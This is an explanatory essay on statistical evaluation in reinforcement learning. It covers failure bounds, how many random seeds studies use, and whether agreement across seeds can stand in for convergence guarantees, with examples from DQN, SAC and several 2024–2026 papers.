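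Applying these tools to other benchmarks weakened many published claims. On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with varying levels, several algorithms published as improvements had an estimated chance of only 50% to 70% of beating an older algorithm on a randomly chosen game.

The interquartile mean can hide failures, which is a serious weakness when they matter. Suppose a method scores 100 on a single task in 80% of runs and 0 in the other 20%. Its mean is 80, but its interquartile mean is 100, the same as for a method that never fails. Patterson and colleagues object that researchers who discard failed runs ignore an algorithm's shortcomings.

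The objection is weaker for a pool of many games, because the lowest quarter of scores then comes largely from very hard games. A failed run on an easier game joins that quarter and pushes another score into the middle half. This lowers the interquartile mean slightly, by the same amount whether the run was poor or catastrophic. Patterson and colleagues accept the measure for collections of tasks, which they say was its intended use. Publishing a performance profile alongside the interquartile mean largely answers the objection, because the profile shows the failed runs.

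### Showing that failure is rare

If a method fails with probability $p$ in each run, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. A failure rate is hard to reconcile with a perfect record if it would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence therefore satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

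For large $n$ this is close to $3/n$.

| Runs, none of which failed | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

This bound is valid only if the researcher defines failure before seeing the results and counts every run. Patterson and colleagues warn against dropping a run that diverged or repeating it with another seed. One failure in 100 runs raises the bound from 3% to 4.7%, so replacing that run would make the reported bound too low.

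The bound makes no assumption about the size of the failures. The average and standard deviation of ten good runs cannot give a better bound without an assumption about the part of the distribution that those runs missed. Such an assumption can be risky. On PuddleWorld, 5% of DQN runs were bad, and a researcher would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run.

Gopalan and Thoppe support their criticism of DQN partly by citing a report by Patterson and colleagues of "(rare) catastrophic failure events" on nearly every task tested. The quotation is from the 2023 version of the paper, and a later version describes the same failures. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, some agents flew away and collected huge penalties until the episode ended. In Cliff World, some agents stayed stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately.

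The passage gives no run counts or failure rates for Lunar Lander or Cliff World, so it doesn't show how rare catastrophic runs are on those tasks. The paper does give counts for other tasks, with 1,000 agents on Mountain Car and 250 runs behind the estimated average on PuddleWorld. The passage is good evidence that catastrophic runs occur on simple, standard tasks, but it isn't evidence for the much higher failure rate that Gopalan and Thoppe found on random tasks.

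A short limit on episode length can make failures look milder. In Mountain Car the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the top, so an agent that never gets there scores −200 if episodes stop after 200 steps and −10,000 if they stop after 10,000. Patterson and colleagues tested another neural-network method, EQRC, with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits gave better averages and much less variation between runs, partly because a short limit also returns a stuck agent to the start, which makes the task easier.

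### How many runs researchers use

Five seeds or fewer were the norm when Colas and colleagues wrote in 2018, although Horia Mania and colleagues used 100 that year in a study of random search. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 runs were still usual, largely because Atari experiments require so much computation.

The number of seeds used in 2026 varies widely. Verma describes one or three as usual for language-model results. Haridevan and colleagues used five for their drone, and Tanaka and Mahmood used 100 for each control task.

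Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and warn that even 30 can be too few when the distribution is heavily skewed. They accept three runs when both the agent and the environment are deterministic. For claims about a group of tasks, they suggest spreading the runs across the group. In their example with five algorithms and six tasks, ten runs per task were too few to rank the algorithms on any single task, but the 60 runs together gave a much clearer ranking.

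## Whether robustness to seeds can replace a guarantee

Running a method with enough random seeds can establish how well it performs on the task tested. Researchers often use such experiments to argue that the method is stable in general. A convergence theorem can sometimes support that claim, but agreement between seeds is evidence of stability only on the task tested.

### Seeds in place of theorems

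Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) acknowledge in *Can we hop in general?* that researchers use benchmarks "in lieu of mathematical yardsticks" because rigorous guarantees are often too hard to obtain once a method combines function approximation, exploration and a large problem. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, and researchers usually repeat the runs with new seeds to check that a good score was not luck.

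*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced SAC, relies on seeds more directly. It names "brittle convergence properties" as one of two major problems with deep reinforcement learning, because they require careful tuning. It then calls its own method "very stable" and cites "very similar performance across different random seeds". This evidence compares runs that differ only in the seed, although the problem it names concerns convergence and tuning.

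*Simplifying Deep Reinforcement Learning via Self-Supervision* (2021) tests a new method on 100 seeds "to rigorously evaluate its stability" and reports consistent performance on at least 80% of them. This sample is far larger than usual, and it is more informative than five matching curves because it includes the runs that had different results.

None of these passages claims that seeds prove convergence. The reasoning from agreement to general reliability is mostly implicit. Written out, it has five steps:

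1. No theorem covers the method as people run it.
2. Runs with different seeds are a sample of the method's possible outcomes.
3. The sampled runs agree and score well.
4. So a new run will probably score well.
5. So the method will also do well on new tasks, with new settings or over longer training.

### From the tested runs to the next one

The conclusion about a new run is sound if the sample of seeds is fair and large enough. The lack of a convergence theorem explains why the researcher ran an experiment, but the inference doesn't depend on it. The same reasoning would work for tabular Q-learning, which has a theorem.

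Suppose a researcher fixes $n$ seeds in advance, reports every run, and then starts one more run of the same program with a new seed. The $n+1$ runs are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to be the worst. The chance that the new run scores below all the earlier ones is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1},$$

which is 17% after 5 runs, 5% after 19 and 1% after 99. This holds for any distribution of scores. It is an average over many such experiments, though. A researcher who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% or 1% needs about three times as many runs, according to the zero-failure bound.

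If the researcher tuned the settings on the reported seeds, the sample is biased. Testing the chosen settings on new seeds fixes this. But a user who will have to tune again needs to know how reliable tuning and training are together. To measure that, a researcher would have to repeat the whole search several times with new seeds.

Seeds can also agree on a bad score. On the problem where linear DQN always converges to the worst policy, a researcher could correctly predict the next run from earlier seeds, but it would be just as bad. The researcher would notice the failure only if they knew what a good score was. On Atari games, researchers can compare scores with those of random play and human players. In a new industrial control problem, nobody may know the best achievable score, so a method that fails consistently can look like a decent method on a hard task.

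### Longer training

A seed experiment varies only the seed. Two methods could get identical scores for every seed under the tested conditions but very different scores under any others, and running 5,000 seeds instead of 5 would not reveal the difference. Any confidence about other conditions therefore depends on assuming that they are similar enough to the tested ones, and a seed experiment does not test that assumption.

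The two-cell corner of the warehouse shows how value estimates can be accurate on every seed and still diverge with longer training. If the engineer puts the cart back in cell 1 every 20 steps, the TD weight diverges, but with a step size of 0.01 it grows by only about 0.2% between resets. If every seed starts the weight at around 0.001, both value estimates are within 0.01 of their correct value of 0 after 10,000 updates, but they reach about 47 and 94 after 100,000.

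Gradient TD's average update converges in the same setting, but with the same step size the method needs about 2.2 million updates to halve the error. A short seed study would reveal this slow learning but miss the later divergence of ordinary TD. A convergence theorem would rule out divergence for gradient TD but would not show that it learns this slowly.

In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) chose DQN's settings using only the first 100,000 steps of training, then ran it for 10 million. On one task, a version of pole balancing that never ends and whose rules never change, DQN also learned quickly and then collapsed. It collapsed under all three methods they tried for choosing the settings, including one that selected for seed robustness over the short period by picking the settings whose worst seed did best.

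The short tuning period favoured settings that learn fast. On pole balancing, the researchers chose an exploration rate of 1% after short tuning, compared with 10% when they tuned over all 10 million steps. The second task was to catch falling objects while the inputs occasionally changed places. There, short tuning led to a learning rate ten times as high as tuning over the full run did.

Several modifications to DQN reduced the collapse, but their benefits also depended on the task. DQN with layer normalisation did consistently well on pole balancing. It failed in Jelly Bean World, a large grid where some items switch between good and bad every 150,000 steps, even though the researchers tuned on 20% of that run.

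Tuning over the full length of training does not solve the problem for an agent that will have to keep learning. In *Position*, the later version of the paper, Mesbahi and colleagues report that all algorithms succeed equally when tuned this way. With limited tuning, the algorithms designed for continual learning do better. A seed study on fully tuned agents could therefore show excellent agreement across seeds for every algorithm without showing which ones would keep learning over a lifetime of unknown length.

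### New tasks

Voelcker and colleagues found that algorithms' scores and ranking both changed between two tasks that most researchers would consider nearly the same. In both tasks, an algorithm has to make the Hopper robot move forward, but one comes from a software library called Gym and the other from the DeepMind Control Suite. With 30 seeds for each algorithm, SAC solved the Gym version but struggled with the DeepMind version. MBPO and ALM, which learn a model of the environment, did as well as SAC or better on Gym but earned no reward on the DeepMind version.

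The DeepMind version gives the robot an extra joint and always keeps the reward between 0 and 1. When the robot falls over, Gym starts a new episode, while the DeepMind version leaves it on the floor earning nothing until 1,000 steps have passed. To test whether the restarts explained the gap, the researchers removed them from Gym. MBPO then scored worse, but ALM and SAC scored about the same as before.

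Restarts also affected what kind of behaviour DIAYN learned. This algorithm learns a variety of behaviours without any reward, and its developers had shown it learning to hop and move in different ways on the Gym version of the task. On the DeepMind version it learned a set of motionless poses, which satisfy its objective because they are easy to tell apart.

One could object that different tasks give different results, but Voelcker and colleagues reply that a benchmark is useful only if it represents a wider group of problems, and that two versions of Hopper should belong to the same group. The reply is persuasive, but the evidence comes from one robot. The original papers on all four algorithms also reported results on the Gym version, so the algorithms may have suited it better from the start. The experiment therefore shows that agreement across 30 seeds can be misleading about a closely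 related task, but not how often this happens.

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, finds that an algorithm's rank can also differ between little data and plenty, and concludes that the standard way of evaluating algorithms led one line of research to incorrect conclusions.

### A theorem and a seed study compared

The table compares the two kinds of evidence.

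| | Convergence theorem | Seed study |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | every problem and data source that meets the assumptions | one program, one task and one choice of settings |
| Assumptions | often impossible to check, such as a network that can represent $Q^*$ exactly | a fair sample of runs, and a new run under the same conditions |
| Time horizon | usually the limit, sometimes a stated number of steps | the length of the tested runs |
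| Quality of the limit | whatever the theorem guarantees, from the best policy to mere boundedness | the measured score, with no indication of how much better a policy could be |

A theorem's wide scope is valuable only if its assumptions hold, and the theorems closest to DQN rely on assumptions that usually do not hold in practice. A seed study avoids this problem because it tests the actual program, including any bugs.

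Sometimes the problem itself does not match the theory. Researchers usually describe each game in the Atari benchmark as a Markov decision process. In the usual setup, the program repeats each of the agent's actions for four frames and merges the last two into one image, and the agent sees the four most recent merged images. These images do not contain everything relevant about the game, so Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that the agent faces a partially observable problem. Changing how many frames each action is repeated for, or how many images the agent sees, had a large effect on DQN's scores.

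Most agents learn from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so a bonus of 1,000 points counts the same as a single point. They maximise a discounted sum of these clipped rewards, but researchers report the undiscounted game score. Even a complete convergence proof for DQN would therefore not be a proof about the reported score.

These details also make it harder to say what a seed study has tested. In some games the player has several lives, and the software can treat the loss of a life as the end of an episode. Among popular libraries, this option is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium and on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. Castro found that this setting can change DQN's performance considerably. Two research groups could each run 100 seeds of "DQN on Breakout" and get results that vary little within each group but disagree between groups, because their libraries define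 the task differently.

Castro also compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games, and the ranking depended on the subset. Some of this variation may be noise, since there were only five seeds per game, but many published papers choose their own subset and use no more seeds. Among other things, Castro recommends stating exactly how the code corresponds to the mathematical problem, tuning on one set of games and evaluating on another, and reporting results game by game.

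### What a deployed system needs

The case for relying on experiments is strongest when a user needs a good policy for one task by a certain date. Such a user cares little about what would happen after infinitely many training steps. If training produces a good policy, the user can save it, stop training and test it directly, so it doesn't matter whether further training would have ruined it.

In *Position*, a paper on how researchers use simulators, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) show how much this purpose matters by distinguishing between solving a simulator and using it as a proxy. Someone who wants the strongest possible Go player is solving a simulator, because the game on the computer is the real problem. A researcher developing a method for controlling a water treatment plant may instead use a simulator as a proxy for learning at the plant, where every mistake has consequences.

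One example is a learning curve, averaged over 20 runs, that rises and later falls. This is a good result if the goal is to solve a simulator, since the best saved policy performs about as well as many leading algorithms. But it is a bad result for an agent learning at a real plant, because its performance gets worse as it keeps learning.

When the goal is to solve a simulator, poor seed robustness mostly means more training runs. If only one run in ten succeeds, the user trains about ten times and keeps the successful policy, provided new test episodes confirm that it is good. This is harder to accept when training at a real plant, because the nine failed runs would happen on the plant itself.

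Vandergrift and colleagues point out that standard experiments often use a simulator in ways that a real system would not allow. For example, a researcher tuning an agent can try hundreds of settings, discard the failures and restart the simulator each time, but nobody can undo a month of bad decisions at a plant. Published curves also often come from separate test episodes with exploration switched off, which hides the harm exploratory actions can do. In the group's tests with SAC and DQN, these curves were smoother and higher than the returns the agents earned while learning. The gap was fairly small, but it could be much larger where a single exploratory action can do serious damage.

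Parallel copies of the task matter more. PQN, which works without a target network, gets much of its speed from running many copies at once. On Asterix, a simplified Atari game, Vandergrift and colleagues found that it learned much more slowly with one copy than with 128. Adjusting how much data PQN collects between updates can restore the performance per update, but not the speed. Even if the results with 128 copies had agreed across any number of seeds, they would have given a plant operator almost no information about learning from one plant.

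The purpose is not always obvious. Vandergrift and colleagues give the example of Dreamer, an algorithm that learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft. Dreamer learns its own model of the game in order to plan, which makes sense for a robot that has no simulator of the world. But its developers trained it with 64 copies of Minecraft at once, which makes sense only for solving the game. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) similarly argues that researchers confuse two uses of simulators, as a "digital twin" and as a "vibe simulator", and that this can harm practical projects.

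Testing a fixed policy before deployment doesn't show how it will perform if conditions later change. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper on deployed reinforcement learning, note that most systems in use stop learning before deployment and are retrained when their performance drops. They identify four sources of change after deployment and argue that the best agents would keep learning. The algorithm's long-term behaviour would then matter again, and a convergence theorem for a fixed problem may not cover it either.

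### The cost of a rigorous benchmark

Researchers could try to establish general reliability by testing many seeds on many tasks. In *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) calculated how much computation this would take. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks, for a total of roughly 37 million runs, and treated the results as the true distribution of scores. They then drew 1,000 simulated experiments from this distribution for each of several sample sizes, between 10 and 1,000 seeds, and checked how often the confidence intervals contained the true averages.

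Combining the tasks into one score requires weights. With equal weights, an algorithm can come first just because the benchmark contains many tasks that suit it. The researchers therefore also tried adversarial weights, calculated as the solution to a game, so that no algorithm could win through a lucky choice of weights.

| | Equal weights | Adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds per algorithm and task before the intervals are reliable | more than 100 | more than 10 |
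| Average width of an interval with 100 seeds, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1 | 0.150 | 0.183 |

The adversarial intervals are reliable with fewer seeds only because they are so wide that they rarely separate the algorithms. Identifying the best algorithm with them could take 1,000 or more seeds for each algorithm and task, unless one algorithm is best on every task. Jordan and colleagues note that highly cited papers often use one, three or five seeds, and estimate that reliable intervals would need at least 20 to 50 times as much computation. If each run takes an hour, testing eight algorithms on 14 tasks with 100 seeds takes 11,200 hours, or about 15 months on one machine, and using 1,000 seeds takes almost 13 years.

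These figures apply to ranking several similar algorithms across tasks, which is demanding. Jordan and colleagues also corrected their intervals for 112 comparisons, so each interval needed a confidence level of about 99.96%. The bootstrap is least accurate at such high confidence levels, which probably explains part of the gap between their 100 seeds and the 10 runs per game that Agarwal and colleagues found fairly adequate for the interquartile mean. Far fewer runs can support a claim that one method seldom fails on one task, which requires no ranking.

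Their second objection is that a benchmark can show that an algorithm worked but not why, and users need to know why to judge whether it will work elsewhere. They propose giving more weight to what they call scientific testing, meaning controlled experiments that test an idea about how an algorithm works. They found benchmark results in 91% of 144 empirical reinforcement-learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and scientific testing in 35%.

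### Whether seeds are independent evidence

Philosophers of science call a result "robust" when several independent methods support it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes a four-step test for this. The investigator compares a variety of independent methods, looks for what stays the same across them, works out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and explains any cases where it fails.

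Agreement of this kind is powerful because independent errors rarely coincide. If each of $m$ methods is wrong with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is $p^m$. For ten methods that are each wrong 10% of the time, this is one in ten billion. But suppose there is also a probability $q$ that all the methods share a flaw that makes every one of them wrong. The probability becomes

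$$q + (1-q)\,p^m .$$

With $q$ at 5%, it is just over 5%, and adding more methods with the same flaw cannot reduce it below that.

Wimsatt gives an example from biology. Twelve mathematical models all seemed to show that natural selection between groups of animals is almost never important. Biologists with different views had built them, and most of the models' simplifying assumptions differed. The biologist Michael Wade then bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that selection between groups had strong effects. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that recurred across them. Every model used at least three, five models used all five, and each assumption made selection between groups look weaker. Wimsatt calls agreement that comes from shared assumptions like these pseudo-robustness.

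Runs that differ only in their seed have much more in common than those models did. Does this mean they don't count as independent evidence?

Whether robustness to seeds can replace a guarantee depends on the claim. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, explain that pieces of evidence need to be independent given the hypothesis. If two observations are each three times as likely when a hypothesis is true as when it is false, and they are independent in both cases, then together they are nine times as likely. A shared assumption is a problem only if it is doubtful, since the agreement may then come from the assumption instead of from the truth of the hypothesis.

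Each new seed is independent evidence that this program will succeed on this task, because the code and task that the runs share are part of that claim. Whether the method works on most tasks remains in doubt, because all the runs use the same task.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Before any experiment, a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a method works on most tasks, a 30% chance that it works only on the task it was designed for, and a 20% chance that it succeeds in only half of its runs even on that task. In the first two cases, every run on the original task succeeds. On a new task, a run has an 80% chance of success if the method works on most tasks and a 10% chance otherwise.

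| Evidence | Works on most tasks | Works only on the original task | Unreliable even there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10 successful seeds on the original task | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 successful seeds on the original task | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 10 successful seeds, then one success on a new task | 93% | 7% | below 0.01% |

The first ten seeds support the general claim a little, because they rule out the possibility that the method is unreliable everywhere. The next 990 add almost no evidence. A single run on a new task adds far more, although how much depends on how different the task is.

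### Better evidence for new tasks and settings

The reasoning that leads from tested runs to a new run can also cover new tasks and settings if the researcher draws those at random too. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) uses a measure of this kind:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(h,m)}\big(X_{h,m} > \tau\big).$$

Robustness here is the probability that an algorithm scores above a threshold $\tau$ on a randomly chosen task $m$ with randomly chosen hyperparameters $h$. In the experiments, adding a replay buffer to two variants of SAC improved this probability at every threshold, so the benefit of replay doesn't depend on a single choice of hyperparameters. Replacing one kind of value estimate with another made hardly any difference.

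The measure still depends on the list of tasks and the range of settings that the researchers chose. Including unreasonable step sizes would make every algorithm look worse, and results on video games may be a poor guide to performance in water treatment. If 59 combinations of task, settings and seed, drawn at random from those the researchers chose, all succeed, the failure rate across that population is below 5% with 95% confidence. Testing 59 seeds on one task supports that conclusion only for that task.

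To test longer training, a researcher can follow Mesbahi and colleagues, who choose the settings on a short first part of training and then run the agent for much longer. This tests the kind of extrapolation that a user has to make, though it doesn't rule out a collapse after the longer run ends.

Testing the mechanism can reveal a problem before it appears in the scores. In the two-cell corner, the estimates looked fine after 10,000 updates on every seed. A researcher who suspected off-policy divergence could have counted the updates on each cell over a few hundred steps of one run and calculated $A = 0.04 - 1.02 \times 0.05 = -0.011$. Because $A$ is negative, the weight will eventually diverge. The calculation is much harder in a deep network, but a researcher can still measure whatever should change if the proposed explanation is right, as Bjorck and colleagues did with the actor's outputs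 in failed walking runs.

Jordan and colleagues suggest a version of this for tasks where even a second run would take too many resources. The researcher pauses training, briefly switches to a different exploration method, measures the effect, and restores the agent to its earlier state before trying another. One long run can provide several controlled comparisons this way, although they all come from the same seed.

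Researchers can measure how far a learned policy is from the best one on small problems with known answers, but not on large benchmarks. Jordan and colleagues used a grid of four rooms with two goals, one 10 steps from the start and worth 5, the other 17 steps away and worth 10. The agent's moves sometimes went wrong at random. The grid is small enough to calculate the best possible value of every state for an agent that explores epsilon-greedily. They tested five versions of a SARSA algorithm, with 100 runs each. Some versions gave the agent a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, and some started episodes in states it had seldom visited.

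Starting in rarely visited states improved the policy over much more of the grid, and worked about as well as starting anywhere at random. But none of the five versions came close to the best possible values, even after many thousands of episodes. Jordan and colleagues suspect that the constant step size was partly responsible, but left testing this for later. Their suspicion is plausible because the convergence theorems for tabular methods require step sizes that shrink. A researcher could test it on the same grid by changing only the step-size schedule.
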